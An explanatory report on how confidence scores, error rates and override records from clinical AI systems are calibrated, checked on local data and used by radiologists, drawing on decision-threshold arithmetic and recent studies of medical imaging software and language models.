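# Communicating AI uncertainty to clinicians: confidence scores, error rates and override records

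## The decision to accept or override an AI output

Clinical AI systems take in a medical image, a set of laboratory values or a trace from a bedside monitor and return a finding or a risk. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The tools that the FDA approves for clinical decisions typically play a supporting role (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires continuing human oversight of it. So a person decides, case by case, whether to accept the output.

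Developers usually show a signal beside an AI output to help clinicians decide whether to accept or override it. A signal is anything that indicates how far to rely on the output. The most common signal is a confidence score, a number the model assigns to its own output, which may or may not be the probability that the output is correct.

For example, a man has a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker that can point to prostate cancer. The AI output for his MRI scan is "no disease, 92% confident", where disease means high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. The radiologist looks at the same scan and finds a small dark area suspicious. She can accept the AI output and send the man home, to return for monitoring, or she can override it (act against it) and recommend a biopsy. She can also take a second look or ask a colleague first, but she still has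 to make the same choice afterwards.

### Reliance and trust

Research on human-AI decisions usually defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A radiologist over-relies on an AI if she accepts its negative result for a man who has cancer, and under-relies on it if she sends a healthy man for a biopsy despite a negative result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses these definitions in a review of 22 experiments. Twenty of them recruited novices, so most of that literature is not about clinicians.

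Raees and Papangelis also distinguish reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice. A radiologist with a long worklist may rely on software that she does not much trust. A signal ought to produce calibrated trust, which is reliance that rises and falls with the AI's actual chance of being right in the case at hand. A radiologist who accepts every output from a very accurate system will do well on average, but her trust is not calibrated, because she would accept wrong outputs as readily as right ones.

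Automation bias is the habit of deferring to an automated system even when one's own judgement would have led to the correct answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes it as most dangerous when time is short, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative, conditions that generally apply in a radiology reading room. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Even among very experienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

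### The threshold for acting

Whether the radiologist should accept depends on the probability of disease and on what each kind of mistake costs. Write C_FP for the harm of a false alarm, here an unnecessary biopsy with its pain and its risk of sepsis, and C_FN for the harm of a miss. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and no biopsy has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The biopsy is the better choice when the second quantity is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

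p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Agarwal and colleagues give the same rule in odds: act when p / (1 − p) exceeds C_FP / C_FN. The odds form is easier to use when there is a second piece of evidence.

Only the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of an unnecessary biopsy matters, and it can be worked out from a doctor's answers without mentioning utilities. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. Her threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so she treats a miss as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies the same arithmetic to a man who would want a biopsy at a risk of 20% but not below it, and who therefore regards a miss as four times worse.

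There is no single correct ratio. Vickers and colleagues put a younger patient with school-age children towards the low end, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures towards the high end. They think it unreasonable for anyone to demand a risk above 20% before agreeing to a prostate biopsy. A later prostate study, *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, evaluates thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%, with a warning that none is a universal cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from radiologists' follow-up recommendations on chest X-rays that the radiologists weighted a false alarm half as heavily as a miss, which implies a threshold of about 33%.

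Suppose that for the patient in the scan example, a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, so the threshold is 10%. If the AI's negative reading has a 92% probability of being right, the probability of disease is 8%. That is below the threshold, so the radiologist should accept the reading if she has no other information.

That calculation does not use the label "no disease". A classifier normally picks whichever label is more probable, so its label changes at 50%. For a patient with a 15% risk, the same software would print "no disease, 85% confident", but at a threshold of 10% he needs a biopsy even if the scan looks clean to everyone. It can therefore be a mistake to ask a clinician whose threshold is far from 50% to accept or override the label.

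### Calibration and discrimination

"92% confident" means an 8% chance of disease only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 92% of all outputs marked 92% are right, and likewise for every other score. If outputs marked 92% are right only 85% of the time, the man's risk is 15%, and the radiologist should have recommended a biopsy before she noticed anything.

Discrimination, by contrast, is how well a score separates correct outputs from wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation and depends only on how the score ranks cases. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer-risk model, whose score has to separate patients with high-grade disease from those without it. Dividing every predicted risk by 10 would leave the ranking and the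 AUC unchanged, but a man at 40% risk would be told that his risk was 4% and would decline the biopsy.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination, meaning it doesn't separate correct outputs from wrong ones. If an AI is right on 92% of scans and reports 92% confidence on every scan, its score matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help the radiologist find the 8% it got wrong.

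### Adding what the clinician sees

The radiologist also has the dark area as evidence. To combine it with the AI result, she needs its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often such a finding appears in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If a dark area of this kind appears in 40% of men with high-grade cancer and 20% of men without it, the likelihood ratio is 2.

After the AI result, the odds of disease are 8 to 92, or about 0.087. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 0.174, or a probability of 14.8%. This is above the 10% threshold, so she should override.

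If an AI's confidence scores are calibrated, then of 1,000 men whose scans it labels "no disease, 92% confident", 80 have cancer and 920 do not. In this example, the radiologist sees a suspicious area in 32 of the men with cancer and 184 of the men without it. The AI's error rate is 8% across all 1,000 men, but 14.8% among the 216 with a suspicious area and 6.1% among the other 784.

How strong her finding has to be depends on the costs, as this arithmetic for the same 92% result shows:

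| A miss is worse than a false alarm by | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed to override |
|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 5% | None: 8% is already above the threshold |
| 9 times | 10% | About 1.3 |
| 4 times | 20% | About 2.9 |
| 2 times | 33% | About 5.8 |

Two radiologists with the same scan, the same score and the same suspicion can justifiably reach opposite decisions. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a radiologist who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should override the AI output, while one who considers it four times as bad should not.

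All of this rests on an assumption, that the AI result and the radiologist's finding are conditionally independent. Among men who have the disease, a suspicious area must be no more and no less common when the AI result is negative, and the same must hold among men who do not have it. Otherwise multiplying by 2 counts some of the evidence twice. The assumption is doubtful here because both readings come from one image. If the dark area had already raised the model's estimate of risk to 8%, the radiologist's noticing it adds little. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in place of 2, the probability is 9.4% and she should accept. (The error can also run the other way, if the model is blind to a kind of lesion that radiologists recognise easily. Then a suspicious area is worth more than usual exactly when the AI result is negative.)

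Agarwal and colleagues tested the assumption by having 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and judging both against the consensus of five specialists. The assumption failed, because even among patients with the same true status, the radiologists' unaided estimates rose with the AI's prediction. But the radiologists also had some information that the AI lacked, since at any given level of AI prediction, their own estimates were higher for patients with disease than for patients without. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, and a statistically optimal combination of AI and radiologist reached 0.88, but the radiologists combined the two sources poorly and did not achieve this gain.

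Clinicians often have information that isn't in the image. An opacity on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has a persistent cough helps to tell which. The model in that experiment had no access to the clinical history. Such history is closer to independent evidence than a second look at the same image.

### What the score leaves out

The radiologist needs to know how likely the AI is to be wrong in this case, given what she also sees. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score averages over everything she might have seen. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can make the score misleading as well as imprecise. In some decision problems, every policy of trusting higher scores more is worse than the best available policy, even though the score is perfectly calibrated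 and the person's own confidence rises with the true probability. For example, if the model gives its highest confidence to scans with a small tumour that a radiologist can easily see, then among the scans that look suspicious to her, a score of 92% could be wrong more often than a score of 85%, and the numbers alone would give her no reason to expect this.

The theorem establishes that such problems exist, but not how common they are in hospitals. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also propose a remedy. If the score is calibrated separately at each level of the person's own confidence, a rule of trusting higher scores more can come close to the best possible. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) provides some experimental support. In its study, 703 people played an online card game with AI help. They did better when the AI's confidence lined up with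 their own, and better again after the researchers had adjusted it in this way. However, a card game is very different from a radiology reading room, and the method needs a record of how confident the clinician was before she looked at the score, which few hospital systems collect.

Clinicians already seem to work with something like this idea. *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with five cardiac critical care clinicians at one hospital about a model that predicts cardiac arrest within ten minutes. They checked its output against their own reading of the patient, and three described a "gut feeling" that drew on cues such as the patient's colour and sweat. The paper concludes that calibration was not enough and that a trustworthy model would be uncertain when the clinician was. The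 sample is too small to settle the question. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, because a model that is unsure only where the clinician is unsure adds least where she needs it most. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) makes the related point that better-calibrated trust may improve decisions only if the human knows something that complements the AI's errors.

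The same gap complicates any attempt to score clinicians on their overrides. In the worked case, biopsies on all 216 suspicious scans find 32 cancers and put 184 men without cancer through the procedure. By the usual definition, the radiologist under-relied on the AI 184 times. But the case counts a miss as nine false alarms, so accepting the AI's result on all 216 scans would have missed 32 cancers, the equivalent of 288 false alarms, and overriding was right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to outcome-based definitions for similar reasons in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and judge whether it is too high or too low by comparing it with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

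Following the AI too often is a different problem from following it in the wrong cases, and the second can do great damage by itself. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Final accuracy is 100% if they override only its errors and 33.3% if they override only its correct outputs.

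### The candidate signals

No signal in current use gives the radiologist her 14.8% directly, but several could bring her closer to it than a bare score does. The simplest signal is the model's raw score, here 92%, which is easy to display but only as good as its calibration. A measured error rate is calculated from past cases instead of estimated by the model. Examples are the share of "no disease" results that missed disease (the false omission rate) and the share of positive results that were wrong (the false discovery rate). An override record gives the share of comparable past outputs that clinicians overrode, so it reflects some of what they saw and the model did not. Regional performance is measured accuracy within one part of the image, one group of patients or one site. Defined words are a fixed set of phrases, each tied to a measured rate, unlike the loose "very likely" that *Combining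 uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) mentions as an alternative to "90% probability". With abstention, the system withholds its output when the model is too uncertain, and the clinician reads the case unaided.

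## Checking what the model's confidence number measures

The "92% confident" beside the prostate scan could be a classifier's softmax output, a vendor's severity score, a calibrated probability, or a number that a language model wrote as text. These can look identical on a screen. Only a calibrated probability can be used directly in the threshold calculation, so whoever approves the display has to find out which one it is.

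### Where the number comes from

A classifier computes a raw number, or logit, for each possible label. The softmax function converts the logits into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Here ℓ_k is the logit for label k. If the logit for "no disease" is 2.44 higher than the logit for "disease", the softmax output for "no disease" is 0.92. The outputs add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula does not guarantee that they are calibrated.

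Language models also have softmax outputs, over the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 2,816 English medical exam questions and recorded the probabilities of the answer options' letters. The model gave its chosen letter a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the questions, and only 65.6% of those answers were right.

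A severity score rates how suspicious an image looks on a vendor's own scale, and the method behind it is often proprietary. Lunit's Insight MMG, for example, scores mammograms from 0 to 100. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* uses the highest score among the four views as the examination's score, with a cut-off of 40 chosen to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* uses the developer's recommended cut-off of 10. A score of 25 would therefore count as suspicious in the second study but not the first, and it doesn't mean a 25% chance of cancer in either.

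Another product, Transpara, scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of it on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave each score to between 9% and 11% of the examinations, so a 10 means roughly "in the most suspicious tenth". Screening found cancer in only 5.5% of the examinations that scored 10, so a radiologist would be badly wrong to read that score as near-certain cancer.

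To produce a calibrated probability, someone has to collect scored cases with known outcomes, fit a function that converts the scores into observed frequencies, and check the result on other cases. The simplest function is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, T. With T = 2, the logit difference of 2.44 becomes 1.22 and the confidence of 0.92 becomes 0.77. With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

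A language model can write a confidence number, such as "95", because the prompt asks for one. It generates that number the same way as the rest of its answer, and the number may not match its token probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) therefore collect both the written number and the token probability for each answer.

A model's stated confidence can help indicate whether its answer is right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two commercial models 99 trivia questions, and the stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. But when they kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words with the same meaning, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed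 a cut-off of 0.8. Because the wording of the prompt can change the score, a hospital that changes the wording has to repeat the calibration.

### Measuring calibration

The usual method sorts outputs into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

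ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past outputs in three bins:

| Mean confidence | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points | 3.0 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points | 0.5 |

The ECE is 6.5 percentage points, or 0.065. The diagram is worth keeping because it shows that the model is overconfident in the two upper bins and underconfident in the lowest, which the ECE doesn't show.

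ECE also depends on the bins. Tahermazandarani and colleagues use 10 of equal width and Mariya uses 15, and some bins may hold very few cases. The Brier score avoids this problem by taking the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. The two measures can disagree. In *endoExplain* (2026), temperature scaling of a colonoscopy classifier lowered the ECE from 0.0167 to 0.0115, while the Brier score went from 0.0205 to 0.0206. Such a small improvement in ECE is poor evidence that the confidence number got better, particularly as the middle bins held few cases.

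A more serious weakness is that opposite errors in two subgroups can cancel out. Suppose the prostate software marked 1,000 scans "no disease, 92% confident", half from a new scanner and half from an old one. If 490 of the results from the new scanner are right and 430 from the old one, the total is 920, and the ECE is zero. But the risk of disease is 2% for men on the new scanner and 14% for men on the old one. The display implies a risk of 8% for both groups, so with a biopsy threshold of 10%, it would wrongly reassure every man scanned on the old scanner.

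In practice, a model's confidence scores may be wrong in the same direction across subgroups but by different amounts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports overconfidence in all three of its chest X-ray set-ups. For collapsed lung in one dataset, calibration was worst on the subgroup of images from one type of X-ray machine, which also had the fewest positive cases. For enlarged heart, the type of machine made no real difference to calibration.

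An auditor who checks only groups chosen in advance can miss one for which the model is miscalibrated. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, recommends a test that searches all the subgroups in the audit data. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) doesn't use named groups and instead looks for regions of the input where predictions are consistently too high or too low.

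A confidence number that hardly varies can also have a low ECE, like the 92% on every scan in the earlier example. Mariya tested two models in two languages and found raw ECEs between 0.242 and 0.486. Fitting a single temperature removed 82% to 93% of that error. But for Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, nearly all the rescaled confidences were close to the model's average accuracy. The AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.60 in English and 0.58 in Arabic.

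### Six limitations of severity scores

Severity scores also raise problems of interpretation. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) list six in *Is a score enough?*, a commentary that draws on psychology and statistics and reports no new experiment.

Scales differ between products. MammoScreen and iCAD are both for screening mammograms, but MammoScreen scores from 1 to 10 and iCAD reports percentages. A radiologist may see several scales in a day, or even for one patient. Scores can also change within a product. An image that scored 3 before a software update may score 2 after it, and the radiologist may not know about the update.

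Radiologists also interpret scores differently. One may think a score of 2 warrants a biopsy while a colleague waits for a 3, and a radiologist's reading of the scale may change as she gains experience with it. She usually doesn't know the distribution of scores, so she can't tell whether a 3 on a 0–5 scale is common or rare, or whether the vendor's training population resembled her own patients. Finally, colours such as red and green carry different meanings in different cultures, and about 8% of men and 0.4% of women of European descent have red-green colour blindness.

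The software update in that list is hypothetical, but Larsen and colleagues measured the effects of a real one by running versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same mammograms. Of 737 screen-detected cancers, 58 rose from a lower score to 10 and 11 fell from 10 to a lower score. One 4 mm tumour went from 5 to 10. The number of examinations that scored 2 rose from 5,930 to 10,684.

The new version was better, with an AUC of 0.976 for screen-detected cancers against 0.949 for the old one. Among examinations scored 10, the share with a screen-detected cancer barely changed, from 5.4% under the old version to 5.5% under the new. At least for the top score, that change is smaller than the commentary's example suggests. But a hospital could not have known about this stability without rerunning old cases, and many individual women's scores did change. Bernstein and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis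 to test, showing local error rates with each score.

### What the 2026 studies found

Recent work on medical language models has focused on whether their confidence separates right from wrong outputs at all. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence could be used to pick out tissue images for specialist review in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*. They gave MedGemma-27b, an open medical model that reads images and text, 10,004 small patches of colorectal tissue and another 7,180 from different patients. For each patch, the model had to name one of nine tissue types and state a confidence from 0 to 100.

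MedGemma was right on 40.6% of the first set and 35.2% of the second, far too few for clinical use. It gave the same confidence, 95, on 96% of the patches. Its confidence separated right from wrong labels with an AUC of 0.499 on the first set and 0.528 on the second, about the same as guessing. Gemma-3, the general-purpose model MedGemma is based on, was less accurate, but its confidence had an AUC of about 0.70 on both sets. Temperature scaling cut MedGemma's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.553 to 0.106, but only by moving every confidence to about 0.5, which was closer to the model's accuracy.

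The researchers also calculated a softmax confidence from the token probabilities for 2,000 patches from the second set. This number did vary, but it was highest for the label that was least often right. MedGemma labelled 57.5% of the patches smooth muscle, with a mean confidence of 0.942, and only 13.0% of those labels were right. Its mean confidence was lower for background (0.805) and fat (0.840), where 88% of the labels were right. A pathologist who reviewed only the low-confidence patches would have checked mostly correct labels and missed most of the wrong ones.

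The token confidence could work well within a single label, with an AUC of 0.904 for background. The problem came from comparing confidences across labels, as any single cut-off does. On both sets, sorting the patches by the past accuracy of the chosen label alone worked better than sorting them by the stated confidence.

The result applies to one model under one family of prompts. Sinhal and colleagues are cautious about the reversed ranking because the 7,180 patches came from only 25 slides. With a restructured prompt, the model's stated confidence showed some discrimination (AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65), although accuracy fell to about 27%.

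Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about an image. The methods ranged from token probabilities to agreement among repeated answers. The team tested the methods on 12 models and 1,680 multiple-choice questions spread evenly over eight kinds of medical image.

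The most accurate model they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did best on MRI, where it got 69.3% of answers right and its uncertainty estimates were most informative. On endoscopy and histopathology, it got about a third right, its ECE was about 0.40, and no uncertainty method had an AUC much above 0.60. So the estimates were weakest where a clinician would most need a warning. But for one small model, a token-probability method tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better on the kinds of image where accuracy was lower.

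Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, depending on the model, while average uncertainty rarely rose to match. Uncertainty on the original question helped somewhat to predict which right answers would become wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best method had an AUC of 0.65, or 0.80 in an easier test that kept the correct option and added the new one. Fazla and colleagues don't think this is reliable enough for decisions about individual cases.

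Tahermazandarani and colleagues ran a similar test on five models with 500 written exam questions. They replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information", and some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. When the correct answer was available, GPT-5, the most accurate of the five, was right on 82% to 84% of the questions and slightly underconfident. This suggests overconfidence isn't a fixed property of language models.

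Retraining can improve a model's stated confidence, within limits. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-4B, a smaller version of the model, each training question ten times under each of four conditions. The conditions paired either the real image or a black one with either the original or altered answer options. They then trained the model to state a confidence close to the share of answers it got right. Averaged over three test sets, ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.155 and the AUC rose from 0.549 to 0.693.

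Most of the rise in AUC came from the test set that matched the training data, where it went from 0.628 to 0.926. On the hardest set, the model got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. ECE there fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but the AUC was 0.514, so the retrained model was less confident overall but its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A rival method had a much better ECE on the matched set, 0.050 against 0.184, but an AUC of only 0.693, because it moved its confidence scores towards the average accuracy. A hospital that chose between the two methods by ECE would pick the rival, whose scores are less useful because they are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

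*CURA* (2026) retrains language models that predict risk from clinical notes. One of its developers told Miller, in *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know*, that the original models often showed near-zero uncertainty. The developer said the method improved calibration on all five prediction tasks without making the models worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients.

The format of the answer may matter as much as the training. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on 450 short logic stories, 300 of which left the answer open. In one, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out only one of them. On these open stories, the model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it replied in words such as "is" or "might be", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80%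 when it had to give a score from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as certain.

The difference is large, but it comes from one model with its reasoning mode switched off, and none of the stories was medical. A 5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean the model is certain that the question has no definite answer. The result is enough to justify testing a numeric display against a verbal one, but not enough to choose between them.

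### Checks on local data

Before clinicians see a confidence number, a hospital can test it on past cases with known outcomes. The cases should come from ordinary local practice, and the test should use the same software version, settings and prompt as clinicians will. The sample also has to be large. In the prostate example, measuring an 8% error rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 700 outputs marked near 92%. With 60 such outputs, the margin is about 7 points, which is too wide to tell whether a man's risk is above or below the 10% threshold.

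Faulty reference labels can distort every later calculation. When Meyer and colleagues inspected each apparent error by hand, the measured accuracy of one model rose from 0.86 to 0.909. If a confident, correct answer is counted as an error because its label is wrong, the model looks overconfident, so a specialist should review the confident errors first. The specialist should also review a sample of the apparent successes, because correcting only the errors can raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

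The stopping results in this table follow from the threshold arithmetic and from the failures in these studies, not from a published standard:

| Check | Result that should stop the display |
|---|---|
| Establish what the number is, and which version and prompt produce it | Nobody can say, or a severity score appears as if it were a probability |
| Plot a reliability diagram, with the number of cases in each bin | The displayed risk and the observed risk fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold |
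| Compute the AUC for right against wrong outputs | The confidence interval includes 0.5 |
| Compare the Brier score with that of showing the average accuracy every time | The model's number is no better |
| Repeat the checks for each predicted label, scanner, site and patient group | One group's observed risk crosses the threshold, or the label with the highest confidence has the lowest accuracy |
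| Count the outputs that are wrong and at or above the "high confidence" cut-off | Their share of all outputs exceeds a limit agreed before the test |
| For a language model, reword the prompt and blank out the image | Many answers cross the cut-off, or confidence stays high without the image |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues call the share of confident wrong outputs the unsafe confident error rate. It needs its own limit because a model can have an acceptable expected calibration error (ECE) and still make a few confident errors in patients whom a miss would seriously harm.

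Some of these failures can be fixed. If the number is only miscalibrated, the hospital can fit a correction on half of its local cases and test it on the other half. If the number doesn't separate right from wrong outputs, rescaling won't help, and the hospital should leave it off the screen. If the number fails only for one subgroup, such as cases from the old scanner, the hospital may be justified in hiding it for that subgroup alone, provided the software can identify those cases before the clinician opens them.

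## How clinicians respond to a displayed confidence number

Clinicians may not make better decisions when they see a model's confidence number, even if the number passes every check. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI's predictions than without them, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

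The AI in this experiment gave a probability for each abnormality instead of a label with a confidence score. Probabilities near 0% or 100% are confident predictions, and those near the middle are uncertain. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. For each abnormality, they used a slider to give their own probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs (airspace opacity) and one in the heart and centre of the chest.

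When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18.3%. The gap between their probabilities and the specialists' verdict did not fall significantly, whereas the clinical history reduced that gap by 4.0%. Carelessness and distrust are poor explanations for this result, because bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, every participant had to pass a comprehension test on the AI before starting, and only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

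The average effect was flat because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the prediction when the AI put the probability of an abnormality below 20%, and worse when the probability was near the middle of the range. The prediction also helped radiologists who were unsure before seeing it, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that there was no abnormality. Few cases had an AI probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about confident positive predictions.

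Extra information cannot make decisions worse on average if a person uses it correctly. So the radiologists must have made mistakes when combining the AI's evidence with their own. Agarwal and colleagues identify two of these mistakes.

### Underweighting and double counting

One mistake was to give the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist revises her estimate with this equation:

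log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + d × log(her own odds)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1). These radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had (estimated b = 0.26) and their own reading nearly its full weight (estimated d = 0.88).

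For example, suppose 10% of patients have an opacity, a radiologist puts the chance at 20% after looking at the image, and a calibrated AI then gives 1%. The odds at 1% are one-eleventh of the odds at 10%, so the AI prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1/11. If the prediction were independent of her reading, her estimate should fall from 20% to about 2%. With the estimated weights, it falls only to 14%. If her threshold for follow-up is 10%, she would still order a test the patient doesn't need.

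The other mistake was to treat the AI prediction as independent evidence, although the AI and the radiologist had looked at the same image. Suppose that the radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 40% and the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is well above the 10% average, it looks like evidence for an opacity, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9. But she has already counted most of that evidence in reaching 40%. Among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to her, an AI prediction as low as 30% may even be a little more common in those without an opacity. If its likelihood ratio among these patients is 0.8, her estimate should go down:

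| How she combines her 40% with the AI's 30% | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| As independent evidence, at full weight | 72% |
| As independent evidence, with the estimated weights | 50% |
| Correctly, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 | 35% |

The experiment showed the same pattern as this invented case. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists' estimates were higher on average with the prediction than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them.

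Underweighting alone cannot explain this. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight, but allows for the overlap with her own reading, benefits less than she could but does no worse than she would without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of their equation. The version in which radiologists treated the AI as independent of their own reading fitted best, and statistical tests rejected the other two.

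They also sorted cases by what happens when a radiologist ignores the overlap. In this table, error is the difference between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, coded as 0 or 1. The average error across the experiment was 0.22.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of cases | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understates what the AI adds | 25.1% | −0.095 |
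| Overstates what the AI adds | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the estimate in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares of cases, the three changes almost cancel out, because a large gain in a quarter of cases offset small losses in the rest.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and these were the cases where the AI helped them. This counts against fear of liability as a simpler explanation, which would have them raise their estimates when the AI detected an abnormality but refuse to lower them when it didn't.

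Based on these results, Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, if missing an abnormality is harmful enough, their best policy sends 51% of cases to a radiologist, who works without the AI's prediction in most of them. Hospitals cannot easily adopt this policy while regulators expect AI to play a supporting role. A smaller change would be to show the prediction only when the AI's confidence is high. The experiment did not test that display, and it might not work as intended, because radiologists would soon learn that a missing prediction means a difficult case.

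The results held under several other definitions of a correct answer. But the experiment compared an AI probability with no AI, so it cannot show whether a probability is better or worse than an AI diagnosis without one.

### Adding a score to a diagnosis

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) made that comparison on a small scale. In the study, 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without AI, then ten with the AI's diagnosis, then ten with the AI's probability for each class. In two further sets, the software also marked the suspected tumour. The AI was right 81% of the time.

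The researchers called a score low if the AI's highest probability was under 90%, and high otherwise. The table gives the change relative to a diagnosis without a score:

| Outcome | Without a score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a five-point scale | 3.031 | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI, on a five-point scale | 3.224 | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
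| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 0.738 | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |
| Time per image | 0.260 | +0.131 (p = 0.009) | −0.012 (p = 0.818) |

Low confidence scores made clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and spend about 50% longer on each image. High scores had no significant effect on any of these. The paper's abstract says high scores "substantially increased trust", but the reported p-value of 0.169 does not support that.

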